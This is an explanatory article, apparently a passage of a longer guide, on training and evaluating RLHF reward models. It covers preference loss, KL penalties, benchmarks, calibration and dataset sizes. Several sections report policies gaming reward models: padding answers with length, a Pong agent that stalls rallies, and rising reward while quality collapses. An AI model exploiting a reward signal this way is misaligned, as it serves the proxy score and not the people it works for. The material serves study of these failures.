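# Collecting Expert Ratings and User Feedback to Train Reward Models

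## How human judgements become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. People judge a sample of the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to give a single score to any prompt and answer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

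Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, and every trial needs a score. A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements and can then score many more trials. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons in total and ran about a million scored trials to train a policy that summarizes Reddit posts.

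### Early history

The current method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, but nobody had a reward formula for that behaviour. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, using clips of the policy's behaviour as it improved.

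Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. In a 2019 project on the same task, labelers and researchers had different ideas of quality, so summaries that scored well with the labelers looked poor to the researchers. The 2020 team therefore trained its labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices against its own. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the RLHF policies wrote longer summaries.

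OpenAI then applied the recipe to a wide range of instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and produced the InstructGPT models. The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the procedure had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

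### The pipeline and its waits

The InstructGPT pipeline has the following steps.

1. A starting model. Developers take a language model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on example answers. The pipeline waits here for people to write the examples. OpenAI's contractors also had to write many of the first prompts, because users rarely sent instructions to the older GPT-3 models.
2. Sampled answers. The starting model writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts. This takes only computer time, provided the prompts exist.
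3. Human judgements. People read the answers and record which are better. This is the main wait. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early material going to waste.
4. The reward model. Developers train it on the judgements and test it on some that they held back. Nobody new has to judge anything.
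5. Training the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm in this early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO). This step needs prompts but no human labels.
6. Evaluation. People compare the new policy's answers with those of the old one. The pipeline waits again, because a rising score from the reward model is no proof that people like the answers better.

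Developers can then return to the second step with the improved policy and collect new judgements, which brings the main wait round again.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a bare choice of one answer over another, and it contains no numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, supplies them. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from the assumption that every answer has a hidden positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

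P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model is usually itself a language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that produces one number, the score. Training then adjusts the model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

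Loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the judge chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge chose B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31.

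Training on a comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The strength of the push equals the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gave A a 0.73 probability of being chosen, the push is 0.27 when the judge chooses A and 0.73 when the judge chooses B. So if A is the better answer, a mistaken choice pushes the scores almost three times as hard as a correct one. This is one reason careless labels do more harm than their number suggests.

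The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people pick one over the other. If 100 judges compare answers A and B and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1.0 higher. A small but obvious improvement can therefore produce a wider gap than a large one that is hard to see.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same probability and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores until the contractors' example answers averaged zero. Comparisons also don't directly show how scores on different prompts relate, since both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. Nor do they show whether either answer was good, because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may only be the less wrong of the two.

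The formula only approximates how people choose. It implies that mistakes disappear as the gap between two scores widens, but real judges make some mistakes however easy the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert raises a deeper problem: people's preferences on complex matters can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each option a single score cannot reproduce that pattern.

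### The forms a judgement can take

The comparison is the standard form, but judges can give their opinion in other ways.

| Form | What the reward model can learn from it | What it costs the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two answers is better, and sometimes by how much; nothing about whether either is good | Reading two answers and making one choice |
| Ranking | The order of every pair in the set: 6 pairs from 4 answers, 36 pairs from 9 | Reading the whole set and keeping it in mind |
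| Rating | A level for one answer, so that two poor answers can both get a low mark | Reading one answer, but holding to the same standard across hundreds |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One answer was good or bad | A click |
| Written comment | What is wrong and where, though developers must convert the words into a training signal | Thinking and writing, often for minutes |

Ranking several answers at once takes less reading than comparing them in separate pairs. A judge who ranks nine answers reads nine texts, while 36 separate comparisons would mean reading 72. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt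 together in training prevented this.

Ratings are easy to collect but hard to keep consistent, because one judge may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their tests with a simulated judge, comparisons worked much better than scores on robotics tasks, where the scale of the rewards varied a great deal, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. According to Lambert, the common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. A team that has only ratings can still create comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

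A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two answers, cannot use it directly. Other training methods can, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

How long a comparison takes depends mostly on what the judge has to review. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. The summary comparisons took thousands of hours in total, or minutes each. The labelers who made them wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, then marked their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence.

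### How far to trust the scores

Once the reward model exists, developers can train the policy towards higher scores for as long as they like. The standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model is the KL divergence. To estimate it, developers sample many answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy favours answers the starting model would seldom have written.

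Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to 0.05 times the natural log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the original model. An answer that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

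Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the scores, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. The final summarization policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained with PPO had KL divergences of 14 and 18. Best-of-N therefore stays fairly close to the starting model, but the model has to write N answers every time.

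Optimizing a policy too strongly against a reward model causes overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training a series of policies under progressively weaker KL penalties and asking labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

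Measuring how true quality changes as a model is optimized against a reward model would be very expensive with human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large fixed reward model as the judge and treated its score as the true quality, or gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices. They found that the gold reward under best-of-N follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold reward therefore rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), with its own fitted constants. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early in their experiments, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Because the judge was simulated, the experiments also leave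 out the gap between what human judges mark as better and what people actually want.

With more comparisons, a policy can move further from its starting point before its true reward peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that this distance, measured in KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among those the judges read, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. Stiennon and colleagues measured such a bias using summaries that people had improved by shortening. Other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63%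 of the time.

### Why old comparisons lose value

Each comparison is evidence about the two answers the judge read, but as training proceeds, the policy produces answers like those less and less often. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a formula for how much weight an old comparison should have under the current policy. If the policy now produces each of the two answers a tenth as often as the starting model did, the comparison should have a hundredth of its original weight. Meanwhile, the answers the policy now tends to produce may hardly appear in the data. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers does not solve this, because a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, and the one that best fits the starting model's answers will generally not be the best fit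 for later ones.

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training, using simulated judgements. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on without end.

The remedy is on-policy data, meaning judgements of answers written by the current version of the policy. Lambert notes that in practice people use the term loosely for answers from the same family of models, and that public evidence on how much it matters is thin. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides some. Reward models from a different model family than the policy, or trained on different prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but lagged when used to train a policy with PPO. The comparison doesn't separate the two kinds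 of mismatch, so it cannot show which one caused the weaker results.

Old comparisons are still worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues kept adding comparisons from newer policies and trained each new reward model on everything they had collected so far. It remains unclear how to divide a budget between collecting more comparisons and collecting fresher ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives theoretical support for both but no rule for dividing the budget.

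### Where automatic checks have taken over

Some tasks no longer need a human to judge each answer. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, run code against tests, or check that a reply follows a formatting rule. Developers can use the result directly as the reward or build comparisons from it. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean entirely in lower case. The model answers once with the lower-case instruction and once without it, and a few lines of code confirm which answer complies, which labels the pair at no cost. In narrow domains like these, automatic pairs can work better than human judgements of quality.

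People remain the reference for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Many teams now have AI models make these judgements too, though the mix of human and AI judgements behind the leading models is not public. Many tasks can only be partly checked. Tests can establish that a program runs correctly, for example, but whether a colleague could read and maintain it is still a matter of opinion. Even where checks do the grading, someone has to supply the problems. Lambert names writing prompts, and writing tasks at the edge of what models can do, as a main use of paid human work today.

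## How to test whether a reward model is reliable

Whether a reward model is reliable depends on what a team uses it for. To sort answers, it only has to rank unseen pairs correctly. Some teams also read its scores as probabilities, for instance to decide which answers a person should check, and those probabilities have to match how often people choose each answer. Training a policy is the hardest use, because the highest-scoring answers must still be good after the policy has been optimized for high scores over thousands of steps.

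The tests take more resources in roughly that order. Accuracy and calibration need only comparisons that the team already has. Public benchmarks add some computing. Best-of-N tests need new answers and a way to grade them, and a trial training run can take hundreds of GPU-hours. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources and drop any reward model that fails them.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

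The team tests the reward model on comparisons held back from training and counts how often it gives the higher score to the answer the judge chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The team should split the data by prompt rather than by pair, because a ranking of nine answers puts each answer into eight pairs, and a random split of those pairs would put the same texts in both the training and test sets.

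A test set is a sample, so its result has a margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a reward model is 70% accurate on 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a team can't tell it from a model that is 74% accurate. The margin falls to about 3 points with 1,000 pairs and about 2 with 2,000. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

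Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both score the same ones, because the pairs they agree on don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose model A gets 72% of pairs right and model B gets 70%. If each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Now suppose both models score the same 1,000 pairs and disagree on 100, with A right on 60 and B right on 40. The margin of error falls to about 2 points, which makes A's lead borderline. Separate test sets would need about 4,100 pairs each to be that precise.

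### How label noise caps the score

The judges' labels contain mistakes, so the reward model is sometimes marked wrong when it is right. If test labels match the true preference 75% of the time, a perfect reward model scores 75%. If errors are independent, a model that is right 85% of the time scores 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5%, because it agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. The noise shrinks a 15-point gap in true accuracy to 7.5 points, so the margin of error on true accuracy is twice the margin on the measured score.

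A team can estimate the ceiling by having two people label the same pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general instructions. The ceiling is higher than 73%, because only one of the two people is wrong when they disagree. If each person independently matches the true preference with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives a q of about 0.84, so the ceiling is about 84%. Having three people label each test pair and taking the majority raises the ceiling, from 75% to 84% in the first example.

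Assuming that labeling errors and reward model errors are independent is optimistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labeling errors that are more likely when two answers are close in quality, and those pairs are probably hard for the reward model too. In an extreme case, the labels and the reward model are always right on half the pairs. On the other half, the labels are coin flips and the reward model is right 70% of the time. The labels are still 75% correct overall and the reward model 85%. But the reward model now agrees with the labels 75% of the time, the same as a perfect one would, so adding more such test pairs could not distinguish the two.

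A score above the ceiling should raise suspicion. In *TASTE* (2026), a set of graphic designs that five designers compared, a randomly chosen designer agrees with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A model that gets every decisive pair right and guesses on the split ones would reach 76.7%. *TASTE* treats anything over 78% as a probable leak of test data or a fault in the labels. A model can also beat the ceiling by learning the judges' mistakes. If the same judges labelled the training and test pairs and they favour long answers, a reward model scores higher for favouring length.

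### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first answer an 80% chance of winning, people choose the first answer about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual win rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose one bin has 400 pairs, with an average prediction of 0.90 and a win rate of 0.76, and the other has 600 pairs, with an average prediction of 0.70 and a win rate of 0.66. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.08.

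Most datasets list the chosen answer first, so their first answer always wins. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by entering every pair twice, once in each order.

Calibration can reveal problems that accuracy misses. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, 13 of their 16 reward models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, but the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. On one dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident. A low ECE alone doesn't prove that a reward model is good, since a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but can't tell which response is better.

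Overconfidence also affects training. Doubling every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, unless the training algorithm rescales the scores. To correct overconfidence, *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real user conversations, fits two numbers, a and b, so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score gap + b))) matches the observed choices. It fits them on half of a benchmark's pairs, and the ECE on the other half is under 3%.

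Accurate reward models also tend to be well calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect link between the two across the reward models on a public leaderboard. The link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small error can make an answer wrong. They leave open whether better calibration leads to a better policy.

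### What public benchmarks measure

A team's own test pairs come from the same judges and prompts as its training pairs, so public benchmarks are useful for measuring how the reward model does on other data. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used one. It consists of pairs from chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and top scores soon passed 90%.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks improved for some models, fell for some and stayed about the same for others. One 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on six other benchmarks, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model from their own new series scored 85.2 and averaged 68.6. They were promoting that series, but other groups had already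 raised the same doubts about RewardBench. A lack of variety among the models may be part of the problem, since 16 of the 20 top models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

*RewardBench 2* makes the test harder by requiring the reward model to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would get all three right only 86% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Ties, one of the six domains, instead has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

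Other benchmarks are narrower. *RM-Bench* (2024) varies the style of right and wrong answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. JudgeBench focuses on factual and logical correctness. The table lists benchmark sizes from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) and Frick and colleagues, along with approximate margins of error at 70% accuracy.

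| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 2,985 pairs | About 2 points |
| *RewardBench 2* | Pick the one right answer out of four | 1,865 prompts | About 2.5 points |
| *RM-Bench* | Pick the better answer whatever its style | 1,327 prompts | Under 3 points |
| PPE Preference | Match a real user's vote | 16,038 pairs | Under 1 point |
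| JudgeBench | Pick the factually correct answer | 620 pairs | About 3.5 points |

The best reward model in the published *RewardBench 2* results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averages 84.1%. It scores 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The second score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points because that domain has only 160 prompts.

General chat models can also act as judges. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a pairwise version of the benchmark. GPT-5 scored 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning 93.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 92.0%. These figures aren't comparable with the 84.1%, because random guessing on pairs gets 50%. On the PPE votes, the same three models scored only 63% to 69%. Individual users' votes are noisy labels, which limits the score any judge can reach and probably explains much of the drop.

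### Best-of-N tests

Best-of-N sampling is a first test of whether a reward model stays accurate under optimization. The policy writes, say, 32 answers to each prompt. The team then draws random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers, takes the answer the reward model scores highest in each, and plots the true quality of these answers against subset size. With a good reward model, the curve rises and then flattens. If it turns down, the larger subsets contain bad answers that the reward model scores too highly. Frick and colleagues drew such curves for tasks with checkable answers, and many reward models' curves turned down on one set of programming problems. Where no program can check the answers, people can compare the reward model's top-scored answer with a random one from the same set, without knowing which is which.

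The same answers can also be used to check how much the scores vary within each prompt. Some training algorithms learn only from the differences between answers to the same prompt, so equal scores give the policy no training signal. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test but gave nearly constant scores within every group of answers examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and trained a better policy. Only eight groups per judge were examined, but the check takes almost no effort.

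Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well, where a reward model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is used. Across 113 reward models, scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from sets of 16, averaged over seven tasks.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Evidence that these tests predict training results is much weaker. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, then ranked the copies using 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the ranking best, and a reward model's score in its weakest category predicted it better than its average score. Overall, the PPE metrics reached a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. RewardBench scores were negatively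 correlated with the trained models' performance. Four of the nine trained models ranked slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error, and the lowest was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of answers, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than PPO does.

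The 2026 studies are, if anything, more discouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their explanation is that accuracy counts all errors equally, although some errors affect training more than others. An undeservedly high score hardly matters if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the score is still below the policy's average. Marking down a mediocre answer can even help, because policies tend to get stuck on answers that are common and fairly good. Their adjusted accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation did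 not exceed 0.4 either.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same starting policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Both judges produce written explanations for their choices, and RRM-32B had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as praising a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

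*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing with judges that choose directly, using creative writing tasks. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the policies trained with them reached a lower peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. The gold evaluator was itself a model trained on Reddit votes, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

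These results can be reconciled with the 0.87. The best-of-N study covered reward models from poor to excellent and took all its answers from an unchanged policy. Most of the training studies compared reward models that were already decent, and training moves the policy towards answers that no benchmark contains. When *RewardBench 2* tried 17 reward models in PPO, its scores were a rough guide among the low-scoring models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy and its prompts. A benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but a team choosing among good ones needs a trial run on its own policy.

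### Signs of an unreliable reward model

A preference for length or style is the most common and most easily checked sign of an unreliable reward model. In the hard pairs of *RM-Bench*, the worse answer has the more polished presentation. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores in which one popular 27-billion-parameter reward model falls from 88.9% on easy pairs to 42.1% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A team can measure how often the longer answer wins in its own test pairs, then check the reward model separately on the pairs where the shorter one won. A reward model that does badly on those pairs has mostly learned to measure length. The bias also carries over into training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more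 stable.

A team that changes its reward model to remove such a bias can estimate before training whether the change will work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the old and new reward models. If the change raises the scores of answers with more headers more than those of other answers to the same prompt, training should produce more headers. The method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast. It was less reliable at predicting whether quality would suffer. Its ranking of the edits was nearly perfect over the first 30 training steps, but for the artificial edits the ranking had reversed by step 200. The tests used a single small model, and the main analysis left out two edits that had made answers run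 to the length limit.

Average accuracy hides large errors on new topics, so the team should report accuracy by topic and, if it can, keep one whole topic out of training to use as a test. But if 2,000 test pairs are split evenly over ten topics, each topic has only 200 pairs and a margin of error of 6 points. Even if the reward model is equally good on all ten, the lowest score will typically fall about 5 points below the average by chance. If a topic appears weak, the team should test it on a second batch of pairs before acting on the result.

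The most serious sign of an unreliable reward model is overoptimization, in which the reward rises while human approval falls. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against ever judging a policy only by the reward model that trained it. In the creative-writing experiments, a policy trained with one of the reasoning judges reached a quality rating of 803, but its rating had fallen to 501 by step 460. A team that looked only at the end of that run would have missed the better policy, so people should compare answers from several points in training with those of the starting model. About 400 comparisons at each point give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, just enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from a tie.

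## How many comparisons a reward model needs

A reward model needs more comparisons when the task is broader or the optimization against it is heavier, so no fixed number is enough in every case. Experiments and theory give some idea of how quickly the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks, and a team can measure this on its own data before paying for more.

### The sizes of past datasets

Developers have trained reward models on anywhere from a few thousand comparisons to more than a million. Among the recent datasets in the table, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes from more than 6,400 paid annotators. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of votes by users of the website once called Chatbot Arena. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), users compared websites that AI agents built for them, and *RightDiff* (2026) reuses pairs from four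 public sources.

| Date | Dataset | Size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | About 65,000 | Choices between two summaries |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | About 33,000 | Prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine answers |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | About 170,000 | Choices between two replies in a conversation |
| 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta's own data) | About 1.4 million | Choices between two answers |
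| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Pairs of answers, each judged by three to five people |
| 2025 | Arena 140K (LMArena) | About 140,000 | Users' votes, including ties |
| October 2026 | Arena Webdev Preferences (*Interaction-as-a-Judge*) | 6,858 | Users' votes between two working websites |
| November 2026 | Training data for *RightDiff* | 55,000 | Pairs selected from a pool of about 109,000 |

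These sizes don't set a rule for a new project, partly because they count different things. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each ranking covered. The 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference represent at least 121,000 separate judgements. *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, has about as many items (37,120), but people rated its answers one at a time.

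The figures also depend on which data the developers left out. Arena 140K includes ties and votes that both answers were bad. About 30% of its votes came after the first vote in a session, usually from the same person on the same topic, so they are not independent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a listing of the same data, has only 128,287 items. For the website comparisons, the researchers had already removed ties, sites that failed to build and votes by people who spent less than a minute looking.

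These developers kept collecting comparisons after they had enough, often taking as many as they could afford or as users supplied. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on Llama 2's comparisons, which works out to between $5 and $6 each. That first Arena release had 33,000 conversations. The 2024 release, which LMSYS (2024) used for a prediction contest, had over 55,000 because more people had voted by then.

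A smaller dataset can also produce a better reward model. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has far fewer comparisons than Llama 2's dataset, scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results. Choosing which pairs to label, as researchers at Google DeepMind have done, or curating the labels, as the Skywork team did, changes how much each comparison improves the reward model.

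### The 2,000-comparison threshold

The best-known minimum comes from the October 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 choices made by a simulated judge with 6 billion parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than giving each answer a 50% chance of winning, which produces a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Best-of-N selection with these models also did little to raise the gold reward, which is the simulated judge's score. Above that threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

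Gao and colleagues tested whether small datasets gave worse reward models only because they allowed fewer training updates. Going through the same data four times did not change the gold reward. One pass over four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, gave a substantially better result. A team below the threshold would therefore have needed new comparisons to pass it.

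The threshold hardly changed with model size, even though larger models start with more knowledge of language and so should need fewer comparisons. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and the researchers warned that it might be an artefact of their setup. They also warned that results from a simulated judge might not hold for human judges.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is now mainly of historical interest. Human judges make mistakes that the simulated judge did not, which should raise it, but today's language models start with far more knowledge than the GPT-3 models in the experiment, which should lower it. The number needed also depends on the task. The simulated robot of 2017 learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, but it had only one behaviour to learn.

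### The square-root-of-log law

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point. Above any threshold, each further comparison would then add less than the one before it.

They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a huge pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant. The team has M comparisons, and the policy may move up to a KL divergence of K from the starting model. The average gain over the starting model then satisfies:

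Gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has one part for K and one for M.

The part about K applies regardless of how much data the team has. The starting model chooses answers without knowing their gold rewards, so it gets the average. To do better, the policy has to shift probability towards good answers, which increases K, its KL divergence from the starting model. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A KL divergence of 2 therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, and doubling this limit requires four times the KL divergence.

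The part about M depends on how many answers the judges have seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can expect only an average reward from those. At best, it finds the best of the 2pM relevant answers. The best of a set of draws from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, it lies about 3.2σ above the mean for 1,000 draws and 4.9σ for a million. The square root of the logarithm comes from this slow growth.

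With a large dataset, a team could achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of this limit by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair of them once. With 2,000 comparisons, it could compare 63 answers in all 1,953 possible pairs, which gives a complete ranking if the judges make no mistakes. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer that its KL budget allows. If judges make mistakes, the team can rank the answers by how often each one won, and the mistakes matter less as the number of comparisons grows.

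#### The experiments

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each of 128 new prompts, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 8,192 answers. The researchers applied best-of-N for many values of N and recorded the highest average gold reward that each reward model reached. They also tried tilting, which gives the same answers different weights to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

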